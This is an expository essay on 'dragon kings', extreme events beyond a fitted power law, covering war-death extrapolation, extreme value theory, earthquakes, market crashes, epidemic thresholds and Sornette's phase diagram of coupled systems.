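# Dragon kings: catastrophes beyond a fitted power law, and the tests for them

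## Power-law tails and what it means to extrapolate them

A dragon king is an event that is far larger than the pattern of smaller events would predict and that arises from a mechanism the smaller events lack. The physicist Didier Sornette proposed the idea and argues that many of the worst crises are dragon kings. Nobody has a long record of catastrophes that killed tens of millions of people, so analysts who want the odds of the next one usually fit a curve to smaller disasters and extend it to larger ones. If the largest events are dragon kings, the odds estimated this way are too low.

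The curve is usually a power law, which allows for far more variation than most everyday quantities show. The tallest man on record was 2.72 metres tall, about 1.6 times the average height of an American. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) imagines that American heights have the same average but follow a power law. Nearly 60,000 Americans would then be as tall as the record holder, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

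### The tail and its two exponents

A quantity has a power-law tail if, above some size h (the threshold), the chance of exceeding a size x falls as a fixed power of x:

$$P(X \ge x \mid X \ge h) = \left(\frac{x}{h}\right)^{-b}$$

The number b is the tail exponent. If b is 1, half of the events above the threshold h are at least twice as large as h, and a tenth are at least ten times as large. A smaller b means a heavier tail, with more very large events. For most real quantities, the formula doesn't hold below h.

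Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log P = -b \log x + b \log h$$

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −b, so a power-law tail looks straight on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. A tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the chance by the same factor, 10 to the power of −b, whatever the starting size. For example, the chance falls by the same factor from ten thousand deaths to a hundred thousand as from ten million to a hundred million. Extrapolating means extending the line past the largest event on record and assuming that the factor stays the same.

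Many papers, including most of those on wars, report a different exponent, alpha, which describes the probability density. The density is roughly the chance of an event of almost exactly size x, and it falls as x to the power of −alpha. Adding up the density over all sizes from x upward gives the exceedance probability, which falls as x to the power of −(alpha − 1), so alpha = b + 1.

Confusing the density exponent with the tail exponent produces large errors. If a paper reports a density exponent of alpha = 1.6, the tail exponent is 0.6, and the chance that an event above the threshold is at least ten times the threshold is 10 to the power of −0.6, or 0.25. Someone who puts 1.6 into the exceedance formula gets 0.025. The mistake is easy to make because 0.025 is the ratio of the density at ten times the threshold to the density at the threshold, but this ratio doesn't account for the range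 of sizes around the larger value being ten times as wide. The wrong exponent understates the chance by a factor of x/h, the event size divided by the threshold, so at a thousand times the threshold the estimate is a thousand times too low.

The two conventions can also make compatible results seem to conflict. In *War Size Distribution*, Rafael González-Val (2014) reports a Pareto exponent for wars that is always below 1, while Clauset reports 1.53. González-Val's figure has to be a tail exponent, because a density exponent of 1 or less would give probabilities that do not add up to one. Clauset's figure is a density exponent, and subtracting 1 gives a tail exponent of 0.53, so both results describe a very heavy tail.

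### Interstate wars from 1823 to 2003

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, argued in the mid-twentieth century that the sizes of wars follow a power law. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) re-examined the statistics of war with modern methods. Its data come from the Correlates of War project, a standard catalogue that lists 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 and records the battle deaths in each. The catalogue leaves out wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths and does not count civilian deaths. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers and the Second World War killed 16,634,907, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025).

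The fitted power law covers wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and has a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. A figure in the 2018 paper, which Clauset reprints in the 2019 chapter, shows that 51 of the 95 wars are in this range. The other 44 were not used to estimate the exponent.

The tail exponent is 0.53, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls to about 30% of its previous value with each tenfold increase in size. Ten million deaths is about 1,416 times the threshold of 7,061, and 1,416 to the power of −0.53 is 0.021. A war that has passed the threshold has roughly a 1 in 47 chance of passing ten million deaths. For one billion deaths, the ratio is about 141,600 and the chance is 0.0019, or about 1 in 540. The table below repeats the calculation with b one standard error higher and lower, and with the wrong exponent.

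| Battle deaths exceeded | b = 0.53 (best fit) | b = 0.60 to b = 0.46 | alpha = 1.53 used by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.1% | 1.3% to 3.6% | 0.0015% |
| 16,634,907 (Second World War) | 1.6% | 0.9% to 2.8% | 0.0007% |
| 1 billion | 0.19% | 0.08% to 0.43% | 0.0000013% |

The uncertainty grows as the extrapolation goes further. Between one standard error below and one above, the ten-million figure changes by a factor of about three and the one-billion figure by a factor of five. Both ranges assume that the power law is the right curve.

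These are chances per war, given that the war has passed the threshold. A new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, and 51 of 95 passed the threshold, or about 28 such wars a century. At that rate, the fitted line implies roughly a 45% chance per century of at least one war with more than ten million battle deaths, and about a 5% chance of at least one with more than a billion (2% to 11% within one standard error).

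Clauset also forecasts a 43% chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War within a century, but uses a more cautious method. The simulation gives each future war the size of one of the 95 recorded wars, picked at random. No simulated war can be larger than the Second World War, so the method never extrapolates. The fitted line gives a similar probability, about 37%. The two methods differ for wars with more than 16.6 million deaths, the toll of the Second World War, because only the fitted line gives them a probability above zero.

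The fitted line continues too far. Taken literally, it gives a war above the threshold a 0.06% chance of killing more than eight billion soldiers, about the number of people alive. That is a third of the probability it assigns to wars above one billion deaths. Any power law with b of 1 or less also has an infinite mean. The average of a finite record is still finite, but it never settles as the record grows. It drifts for long stretches and then jumps when a far larger event occurs. Since a war cannot kill more people than exist, the line has to bend down somewhere before it reaches the size of the human population, but the 51 wars do not show where.

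### How the exponent is estimated, and what the p-value adds

Researchers used to estimate the exponent by plotting a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line by least squares. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested this method on 10,000 artificial data points with a true density exponent of 2.5. It gave 1.39 with equal-width bins and 1.19 with logarithmic bins. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.50.

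For a power law the maximum-likelihood answer is a short formula. With n events above the threshold,

$$\hat{b} = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln (x_i/h)}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat{b}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The exponent b is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of each event's size to the threshold. With 51 wars and b = 0.53, the standard error is 0.074, which agrees with the published 0.07. Because the formula uses logarithms, a single giant event changes b only modestly. Removing the Second World War and keeping the threshold fixed would raise b from 0.53 to about 0.57, a change well within the standard error.

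The threshold has to come from the data too. Setting it too low includes events that do not follow the power law and distort the exponent, while setting it too high discards good data. Clauset and colleagues try many thresholds and keep the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit. As a rule of thumb, they want about 50 observations for a reliable exponent. They needed about 1,000 observations in the tail for a reliable threshold, though this was on artificial data designed to be difficult. The wars just meet the standard for the exponent but fall far short of 1,000 tail observations.

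None of this shows that the power law describes the data well, since one can fit a power law to any data. To check the fit, a computer generates thousands of artificial data sets that follow the fitted law above the threshold, fits a power law to each, and records the gap between each data set and its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose gap is larger than the real one. For the wars it is 0.78, so 78% of the artificial data sets match their fitted laws less closely than the real wars match theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law only when p is 0.1 or less.

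A small sample can get a high p-value even if it doesn't come from a power law. In the same paper's trials, samples of up to about 100 points from a lognormal and an exponential also passed on average. (A lognormal is a distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve; an exponential has a much thinner tail than a lognormal or a power law.) So a p-value of 0.78 for 51 wars does not rule out other curves. The choice of curve matters little within the range of the data, where the rivals nearly coincide. Far beyond that range, according to the paper, they can give enormously different frequencies for rare events such as major earthquakes.

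The test is also largely insensitive to the size of the single largest event. Most of the data lie near the threshold, and the gap depends mainly on the fit there. One war among 51 accounts for about 2% of the cumulative curve, so the largest war could be ten times bigger than expected from the fitted line and the gap would hardly change. Data can therefore fit a power law well overall and still include a dragon king, and detecting one requires tests specific to the largest events.

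### What extreme value theory promises

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a deeper reason to expect power laws in the tails of disasters than their success as a fit. One of its central results is that, for a very wide class of starting distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The shape parameter of this distribution, gamma, determines the kind of tail. If gamma is negative, sizes have a finite maximum; if it is zero, the tail falls off exponentially; if it is positive, the tail is a power law with b = 1/gamma. The war fit corresponds to a gamma of about 1.9.

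This gives the analyst a good reason to extend the line. The upper end of the distribution of war sizes should take a known form, so the analyst does not need to know the full distribution. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) even claims that the theory has no serious competitors for estimating probabilities beyond the observed sample.

But the result describes a limit and does not specify how high the threshold must be for the limiting form to be a good approximation. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) points out that asymptotic models are being fitted to data that are not asymptotic, so the trustworthiness of an extrapolation depends on how well the model fits. Raising the threshold brings the data closer to the limit but leaves fewer of them, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) treats this trade-off between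 bias and variance as inherent in the choice. With only 95 wars, the threshold cannot be raised much to check whether the exponent stays the same.

No war can kill more people than exist, so death tolls have an upper limit. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) accounted for this limit in studying conflicts over the last 2,000 years. They converted the bounded death tolls into an unbounded "dual" variable, applied extreme value theory to it, and used the result to calculate the mean of the actual tolls. The limit makes this mean finite, but it was considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars, so in their analysis the historical average badly understates the danger.

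### One process for large and small

All these calculations assume that the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones. A single power law implies "no fundamental statistical difference" between rare catastrophic wars and common smaller ones, as *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* puts it. Without that assumption, a war that killed 20,000 people is no evidence about the odds of one that kills 20 million.

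For wars, the assumption that the same process produces small and large events has some support beyond the straight-line fit. The 2025 study of escalation by Clauset and colleagues followed annual battle deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and modeled each year's toll as the previous year's multiplied by a random factor. With the intensity of fighting increased, the model closely reproduced the sizes of interstate wars, large and small, over two centuries. But very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, which limited their final size, so the process can change with size in at least one kind of war. The interstate evidence on escalation is also thin, since it comes from 18 wars that lasted more than a year, all after 1945 and none close to the size of the world wars.

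The assumption also has to hold over time. The fit pools wars fought with muskets and wars fought with missiles, and nuclear weapons were used in only one of the 95. A full nuclear exchange would kill people in a way that contributed almost nothing to the war sizes used to estimate the exponent.

Suppose one in a hundred of the wars above the threshold enters a second process that kills a billion people, and the rest follow Clauset's line. A record of 51 wars would then have a 60% chance of including none that entered the second process. An analyst with such a record could fit the line correctly, get a high p-value, and estimate the chance of a billion deaths at 0.19% per war, when the true figure was about 1.2%.

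## What makes an event a dragon king

A dragon king is both a "king", meaning it lies above the tail extrapolated from smaller events of the same kind, and a "dragon", meaning it has a different origin from theirs. An event's size and the fitted power law are enough to check whether it is a king, but checking whether it is a dragon also requires evidence of what caused it.

Whether an event lies above the tail also depends on how many events the record holds. Under Clauset's line, a war above the threshold has a 1.6% chance of killing at least as many soldiers as the Second World War did. The line therefore predicts 0.8 wars at least that deadly among the 51 above the threshold, and there was one. The Second World War was about as large as the line predicts for the largest of 51 wars, so it is not a dragon king.

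### How kings became dragon kings

Jean Laherrère introduced the term "king" in 1996. Two years later, he and Sornette applied it to cities and countries in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*. They ranked French urban areas with more than 100,000 people and plotted the populations so that nearly all fell on a straight line, but Paris was far above it. In a similar plot of national populations, China and India stood out. The name comes from the image of a new king who kills the barons to avoid competition and becomes far richer than the commoners.

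The line in these plots was a stretched exponential, not a power law. Its tail is thinner than a power law's but fatter than an ordinary exponential's. An event can lie above a stretched exponential and still fall on a power law, so an event is a "king" only relative to a stated curve.

Anders Johansen and Sornette described the largest stock market falls as "outliers". They later dropped the word because statisticians usually treat outliers as faulty data to discard (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012, *Dragon-kings*).

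In *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007), Sornette still defined kings by size alone, but he also argued that special collective mechanisms amplify large earthquakes, making them more than scaled-up small ones. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he added "dragon" to the name to stress that these events are "a completely different kind of animal", and gave examples from six systems, including city sizes, market falls and epileptic seizures. He was now measuring kings against a power law, and he argued that the French line had already been close to a power law. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (Sornette, 2026) extended the idea to sudden collapses of political legitimacy and cascades of violence.

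The definition does not settle whether the different origin has to lie inside the system. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, write that the term was meant to emphasise events that build up from within. Yet their list of mechanisms begins with external shocks, and their example is the meteorite associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs. This matters for prediction, since nothing in the behaviour of the dinosaurs or their ecosystems could have warned of a meteorite.

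### Kings that are not dragons, and dragons that are not kings

The failure of a material under stress is one of the clearest examples of a dragon king. When engineers hold a composite sample under constant stress, small cracks form and give off bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law. Then one crack keeps growing until the whole sample breaks. According to Sornette, this final break releases many times more energy than the largest earlier burst, so it lies far above the tail of the power law. It also has a different origin, because the final crack drives its own growth, while the scattered small cracks stop.

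The largest event in a power-law sample can be ten or more times the size of the second largest through luck alone, so a gap that wide does not by itself make the event a dragon king. Given the size of the second-largest event, the largest is a draw that happened to exceed it. If the probability of exceeding size x is proportional to x^−b, the chance that the largest is at least ten times the second largest is therefore 10^−b, however many events there are. That chance is about 30% for the wars in Clauset's data and about 22% for earthquake energies, for which b is near 2/3.

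The 2004 Parkfield earthquake in California may have been a milder case of an event that was unusually large by chance. Li and colleagues discuss the case, which comes from *Black swans, power laws, and dragon-kings* (2012), a review of natural hazards. A line fitted to the smaller earthquakes in the area predicted a largest magnitude of about 5.65, but the actual magnitude was 5.95. Earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so if the line predicts one earthquake above 5.65, it predicts half an earthquake, on average, above 5.95. The chance of at least one above 5.95 is then about 40%.

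Sornette and Ouillon call hurricanes dragon kings, even though their rainfall doesn't exceed the power law that smaller rain events follow. A hurricane works as a heat engine that draws energy from the warm sea surface, and it can sustain itself for days or weeks, while ordinary clusters of cloud fall apart much sooner. In a study by Peters, Christensen and Neelin that Sornette and Ouillon describe, the sizes of rain events follow a power law up to a point and then drop below it, because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. Hurricanes make the largest events much more common than they would otherwise be, but not common enough to rise above the power law. Sornette and Ouillon regard it as naive to require that a dragon king do so. Accepting a separate mechanism as enough stretches the term a long way, because a dragon king then no longer has to be larger than an ordinary forecast would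 allow, which was the reason to worry about dragon kings in the first place.

An event can also be huge and meet neither condition. The three largest insured losses between 1990 and 2004 came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. Janczura and Weron fitted a power law to the upper part of the data and found that all three were ordinary tail events, whose size didn't call for a special mechanism. But when they fitted the power law to all the losses, the two largest were outliers. Whether an event counts as an outlier can therefore depend on which smaller events are used to fit the power law.

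Recording errors can look like dragon kings. If a clerk adds a zero to a death toll, the entry may lie above the tail, and the mistake gives it a different origin from the other entries. The only way to tell the two apart is to check the event's actual size. Badly drawn boundaries can also create false sizes. Laherrère and Sornette thought that administrative borders gave spurious populations, so they counted a city as an area of continuous building with no gap wider than 200 metres.

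### Earthquakes that did not stop

The physicist Per Bak argued that the largest events need no special cause. He and his colleagues studied systems that build up stress slowly and release it in bursts. The standard example is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. The pile steepens until one more grain may move nothing, shift a few others, or set off an avalanche across the whole pile. Avalanche sizes then follow a power law. The pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it, so Bak called the idea self-organised criticality.

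The Earth's crust may work in the same way, with plate motion slowly building up stress and earthquakes releasing it as avalanches do. On this view, as Sornette summarises it, a great earthquake is "just an earthquake that started small ... and did not stop". Whether it stops depends on many details of the stress along the fault, and nothing at the start distinguishes an earthquake that will become enormous from one that will stay small.

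A good deal of evidence supports Bak's view. In an average year there is about one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, 10 to 15 of magnitude 7 or more, and about 150 of magnitude 6 or more. Seismologists call this pattern the Gutenberg–Richter law, which is a power law when expressed in terms of energy. Li and colleagues list many other power laws in seismology, including ones for the lengths of faults and the number of aftershocks that an earthquake triggers. Some apparent departures from the Gutenberg–Richter law have also turned out not to be real. Pacheco and colleagues reported a break at magnitude 6.4 in California, but it was a chance fluctuation. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* says the law holds up to about magnitude 7.5 in California and 8 to 8.5 worldwide.

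Sornette's main reply is that a power law does not show that a single mechanism produced all the events. The same 2007 survey lists more than a dozen mechanisms that can produce power laws, of which self-organised criticality is only one. In some simulations, large and small earthquakes differ from early on. Some ruptures stop soon after they begin without hitting a barrier, and these reach a magnitude of at most about 6 to 6.5. Others run away, and only a strong barrier stops them. The two kinds occur under different conditions of stress and friction, so a runaway earthquake is not just a small one that happened to continue. However, these simulations use uniform faults, and real faults are much more irregular.

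If Bak is right, scientists can estimate how often great earthquakes occur but cannot find a warning sign specific to them, because great and small earthquakes begin in the same way. If Sornette is right, the estimated frequencies may be too low, but the separate mechanism behind great earthquakes may leave traces before they occur. Sornette presents the first as the pessimistic consequence of his theory and the second as the optimistic one.

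A different mechanism doesn't guarantee that an extreme event can be predicted. It may give no usable warning, or it may give warning of the timing but not the size. Sornette says that his method for financial bubbles, which looks for prices that grow faster than exponentially, can predict when a bubble will end but not whether it will end in a crash. Some bubbles end in a plateau or a slow decline, even though the feedback that drives crashes was present.

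### Black swans

Sornette also contrasts dragon kings with black swans, Nassim Taleb's term for high-impact events that people did not expect and explained only afterwards. "Black swan" describes what observers knew and "dragon king" describes how the system produced the event, so an event can be both. It can also be a black swan only for some people. Sornette recounts telling a hedge-fund conference in October 2007 that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008. The audience thought this was impossible because they believed the Chinese government would not allow turmoil before the Beijing Olympics. If his account is right, the index's 20% fall about a month later was a black swan for his audience but not for him.

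Sornette often uses "black swan" differently, for the large events of a power law that has no dragon kings. *Black swans and dragon kings* (2017) similarly describes black swans as outliers with power-law tails and a dragon king as a single outlier "in a league of its own". This usage distinguishes the two by their statistical patterns, regardless of surprise. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021) noted in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans* that the relationship between the terms was still unclear despite considerable research, and proposed a structure for comparing them.

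Sornette and Ouillon also have a practical objection to black swans. They argue that nobody can be responsible for catastrophes that are pure surprises, whereas people can be held accountable for a dragon king that experts could have diagnosed in advance. But a bank that cannot predict a crash can still decide how much it would lose in one, so it seems the bank could still be held responsible for its losses. Taleb's own advice is to limit exposure to extreme events instead of trying to forecast them.

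### Three falls of 10%

Whether an event lies above the tail also depends on what the analyst counts as one event. Sornette illustrates this with a market that falls by 10% on each of three successive days. He puts the frequency of a one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq index at about once every four years, or one in a thousand trading days. If the days were independent, the probability of three such falls in a row would be

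$$\left(10^{-3}\right)^3 = 10^{-9}$$

This probability is one in a billion, which corresponds to about one such crash in 4 million years of trading. Yet many crashes at least this large have occurred around the world in recent decades.

In a list of daily returns, this crash appears as three separate falls, each large but not extraordinary. Sornette found no dragon kings in the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000, which follow a power law in the tail. But analysts can also measure drawdowns, which run from a peak to the next low. The three falls then compound to a single loss of 27% (Sornette adds them to get 30%), and losses like this can lie well above the curve that fits the other drawdowns.

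The one-in-a-billion figure shows that the days are not independent, but not that crashes have a mechanism of their own. Suppose that a 10% fall raises the chance of another one the next day from one in a thousand to one in ten. Three in a row would then happen about once in 400 years in any one market, 10,000 times as often as the independent calculation implies. If small falls also make further small falls more likely in the same way, a crash could just be an unusually long run of normal market behaviour. A crash is a dragon king only if the days depend on each other in a way that appears only at special times. Sornette claims this, but he needs evidence beyond the three-day calculation to support it.

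Boundaries in space raise the same problem. Some seismologists who drew a zone around a single large fault found more large earthquakes than the Gutenberg–Richter line predicted. Others replied that the division is somewhat artificial and that the excess disappears when one looks at the whole region. A fault's influence has no sharp edge, so there is no neutral way to choose the area.

### Is the definition circular?

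With so many choices available, an analyst can easily argue in a circle. The analyst sees an event above the line, looks into its history, finds something unusual and calls that the mechanism. Every large event has something unusual in its history, so this approach would make every event above the line a dragon king, and the term would mean no more than "outlier".

Paris shows how this can happen. In 2007 Sornette called the city a king and wrote that the roots of the effect were "difficult to unravel". In the 2009 paper he attributed its size to centuries of centralised government and treated Paris as a clue that dragon kings come from special mechanisms of amplification. Centralisation is a plausible cause, but he had not used it to predict which countries would have an oversized capital. The same problem can arise in earthquake research. Li and colleagues define dragon-king earthquakes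 by their different mechanism but propose to identify them as outliers from the Gutenberg–Richter law, and *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025) also describes them as statistical outliers. An outlier test measures only size, so it cannot establish the mechanism.

Searching with many measures makes false dragon kings more likely. An analyst who tries 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one outlier where there are none. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* notes that the outliers in financial data often appear only with measures adapted to find temporary dependence. This may be the right way to look for them, but a test should account for the measures the analyst tried and dropped.

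Researchers can identify the mechanism without looking at the sizes of events, which is the best reply to the charge of circularity. Sornette describes an experiment in which Osorio and colleagues did this with epileptic seizures in rats. A theory of interacting units, originally applied to earthquakes, predicted that seizures would follow a power law when the links between neurons were weak, and that a separate group of very large seizures would appear when the links were strong. The researchers strengthened the links with a convulsant drug. In nine rats on a low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest dose they could tolerate, seizure energies followed a power law with an excess of large seizures. The theory predicted these large seizures before the experiment produced them, so the mechanism was not invented to explain them. The drug may have changed more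 than the strength of the links, but this is an ordinary experimental weakness and does not make the argument circular.

The hurricane study also avoided circular reasoning, because Peters and colleagues identified hurricanes by independent criteria before comparing their rainfall with that of other storms. The hurricanes did not rise above the power law, which shows that an event can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other.

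So the definition is not circular, though some applications of it are. In 2007 and again in 2009, Sornette proposed a way to avoid circularity for earthquakes. Seismologists would use the physical models, without the earthquake record, to identify regions where dragon kings should occur, and then check whether the largest earthquakes there lie above the line. Both times, he noted that this had yet to be done.

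## Mechanisms that produce events beyond the power law

In most models of dragon kings, a small disturbance spreads and usually stops by chance, which produces events of many sizes. Occasionally it grows past the point where chance is likely to stop it and continues until it runs out of people to infect or parts to break. These events end up close to the largest size the system allows, so few events fall between them and the smaller ones that stopped by chance.

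### An outbreak in which each case infects 1.5 others

Infectious disease is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose one infected person arrives in a town of 100,000 people where nobody is immune and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. At first, each case infects an average of 1.5 others, which is called the reproduction number, R. The number each person infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events.

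Let q be the probability that the chain of infection started by one person dies out early. If that person infects k others, all k of their chains have to die out, which happens with probability q to the power of k. Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives q = e^(−R(1−q)). The probability that the outbreak takes off is r = 1 − q, so

$$r = 1 - e^{-Rr}$$

For R = 1.5 the solution is r = 0.583, so about 58% of introductions take off. In 22% of introductions the first person infects nobody, and the outbreaks that die out have 2.7 cases on average. Fewer than one introduction in a million dies out after passing 100 cases, because a large outbreak ends early only if every chain of infection dies out. With ten people infectious at once, the chance of that is already only 0.417¹⁰, or about 1 in 6,000.

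An outbreak that takes off ends because too few people are left to infect. Once a third of the town has caught the disease, each new case infects only one other person on average, and the number of new cases starts to fall. People who are already infectious still pass the disease on, so the total goes well beyond a third. Suppose the outbreak eventually infects a share r of a town of N people. Each of the rN cases infects a given resident with probability R/N, so she escapes all of them with probability about e^(−Rr). The share of people who escape is also 1 − r, so 1 − r = e^(−Rr), the same equation as before. An outbreak that takes off therefore reaches about 58% of the town. Nearly all such outbreaks infect between 57,000 and 60,000 people, and almost none end with a total between 100 and 57,000.

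The two percentages are equal only because of the Poisson assumption. *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, by Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, uses a model in which people recover at random times, so some stay infectious much longer than others. With R = 1.5, only a third of outbreaks in that model take off, but those that do still reach 58% of the population.

Bak described a great earthquake as one that started small and did not stop, and the same description fits a great outbreak. Small and large outbreaks spread from person to person in the same way, and nothing about the first case shows how large an outbreak will become. Outbreak sizes nevertheless form two groups with a wide gap between them, so Bak could be right about how events begin even though the sizes don't follow a single power law. The two groups differ in how the outbreaks end, since small ones die out by chance and large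 ones stop when they run short of people to infect. A large outbreak therefore counts as a dragon king only if "a different mechanism" includes what stops an event as well as what starts it.

Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025), in *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, found the same split in a more realistic simulation of Covid-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont. Their model had 4,350 simulated people, one for every thousand inhabitants, with homes, schools and workplaces. They ran it 5,000 times, starting with two infected people each time. About 90% of the runs became full epidemics, most often with around 2,450 infections, and the rest stayed small. When they added the school closures and lockdown of 2020, the runs produced epidemics of every size up to about 1,800 infections, and the gap between small outbreaks and full epidemics became much harder to see. Historical records of outbreaks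 that governments tried to control may therefore show no gap, even if the disease would produce one without intervention.

### What happens as R approaches 1

As R falls, large outbreaks become rarer and smaller, and the outbreaks that die out become larger. The table gives the figures for the same town. The ranges are one standard deviation either side and come from an approximation that holds for large populations.

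| R | Chance of taking off, and share infected | Cases if it takes off | Average cases if it dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 58,300 ± 400 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 31,400 ± 800 | 5.7 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 17,600 ± 1,300 | 11 |
| 1.05 | 9% | 9,400 ± 1,900 | 21 |

At R = 1 the separate group of large outbreaks disappears. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky show that outbreak sizes follow a power law with a density exponent of 3/2 (a tail exponent b of 0.5). The power law stops at a size that grows as the population N to the power of 2/3, about 2,000 people in the town, because an outbreak uses up the people it could infect. After n cases, R has fallen to 1 − n/N, and an outbreak with that R has N/n cases on average. A power law with this exponent that stops at size n has an average of about the square root of n. Setting the two averages equal gives n = N^(2/3).

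The same behaviour occurs in a narrow band around R = 1, which shrinks as the population grows. For a population of 1,000, the band runs from about 0.9 to 1.1. This agrees with Rapallo and colleagues, who found a single group of outbreak sizes at R = 1.1 in populations of a few hundred and two groups at R = 1.5. Near the threshold, any line between small and major outbreaks is partly arbitrary, and *Respondent-driven sampling and an unusual epidemic* (2014) sets it at 2% of the population.

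Just above the threshold, a power law coexists with a separate class of giant outbreaks. At R = 1.1, outbreaks in the town with fewer than 100 cases fall close to a power law with b = 0.5. Extending that line gives a chance of less than 1% per introduction of more than 10,000 cases. The actual chance is about 18%, roughly 20 times higher.

The same pattern can appear when people do not all mix equally. In *Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model on Euclidean network* (2012), where people have positions in space, outbreak sizes form one group below the threshold and two above it, with a power law at the threshold itself. The slope of the power law can differ between settings. The density exponent in that model was 1.41 or 1.13, depending on how the network was connected. *The structure of infectious disease outbreaks across the animal-human interface* (2013) finds that the exponent can change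 from 3/2 to 5/4 near the threshold for a disease that spreads in both animals and people.

### Phase transitions and positive feedback

Even if R rises gradually from 0.9 to 1.1, outbreaks that previously always died out can infect a large part of a town. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition. Mathematicians use the related term bifurcation when a small change in an equation's parameter changes the states a system can settle into.

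The outbreak model is equivalent to percolation, a standard model of connection. In percolation, each pair of people is linked with the probability that one would infect the other, and the outbreak reaches everyone in the same connected cluster as the first case. With few links, all the clusters are small, but past a critical number of links, one giant cluster forms. Li and colleagues regard the giant cluster as a dragon king because the sizes of the other clusters follow a power law up to a cut-off.

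Yukalov and Sornette (2012), in *Statistical Outliers and Dragon-Kings as Bose-Condensed Droplets*, proposed a similar transition for cities. At very low temperatures, many atoms in certain gases collect in the state with the lowest energy, a process called Bose–Einstein condensation. In the model, people correspond to atoms and cities to energy states. If the attraction of cities falls steeply enough from the largest to the smallest, the largest city no longer fits the power law for the others. But each city's attraction is an input to the model, so the model doesn't explain why one capital attracts so many more people than its rivals.

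Positive feedback is at work in the outbreak too, since more cases cause more cases. It can also be strong enough to make the growth rate itself rise. A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate doubles at regular intervals. If the percentage rate is proportional to the quantity's size S, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = kS^2, \qquad S(t) = \frac{S_0}{1 - kS_0t}$$

Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before, and S would become infinite at time 1/(kS₀). No real quantity can become infinite, so the process has to break down before then, as Sornette argues financial bubbles do.

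Snow avalanches are a physical example of feedback that only some events trigger. Sornette and Ouillon describe a review by Ancey of avalanches that ran much further than hazard maps allowed. Some had filled hollows in their path or flattened the forest, removing obstacles that would have slowed the snow. Even a moderate snowfall could therefore produce an extreme avalanche. The evidence comes from case studies, though, and few paths have had enough avalanches for a statistical comparison.

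Golosovsky and Solomon's study of scientific citations, which Sornette and Ouillon also describe, had far more data. It followed 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. Most papers' citation counts grew by random percentages, a process that can produce a power law. The few papers with more than about 1,500 citations lay beyond the power law, and their counts grew steadily and persistently, with little randomness. This growth pattern adds to the evidence from the totals that a different process was at work, but it is not fully independent of them, because papers chosen for their enormous totals will tend to have grown persistently.

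### Synchronisation and Sornette's phase diagram

In many systems, each unit slowly builds up a load, releases it at a threshold and passes part of it to its neighbours. Neurons do this with electrical charge and faults do it with stress. Sornette classifies such systems by their coupling, which is how strongly one unit's release pushes its neighbours towards their thresholds, and their heterogeneity, which is how much the units differ.

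If coupling is very weak compared with heterogeneity, the units release their loads mostly independently. With stronger coupling, one release sometimes sets off others, and the sizes of these cascades follow a power law. If the coupling is stronger still, or the units are more similar, one release can set off nearly the whole system. The units then start reloading at the same time, which makes them more likely to reach their thresholds together next time.

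Sornette draws this as a diagram with coupling on the vertical axis and heterogeneity on the horizontal. Power laws occupy the lower right, and system-wide synchronised events occupy the upper left. Li and colleagues place dragon kings between these two regions, where short bursts of synchronisation interrupt smaller cascades whose sizes follow a power law. They describe the bursts as failed attempts to synchronise completely. In a system that did synchronise completely, almost every event would be giant, so there would be no power law of smaller events for the giant ones to exceed.

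Simulations of blocks joined by springs and dragged over a rough surface behave as the diagram predicts. Sornette and Ouillon report that with stiff springs, slips involving the whole system rise clearly above the power law for smaller slips. Experiments on slices of cortex add to the evidence from the rat seizures. Bursts of activity in the slices follow a power law when excitation and inhibition balance. Slightly reducing excitation thinned the tail to an exponential, while slightly reducing inhibition produced a separate group of very large bursts.

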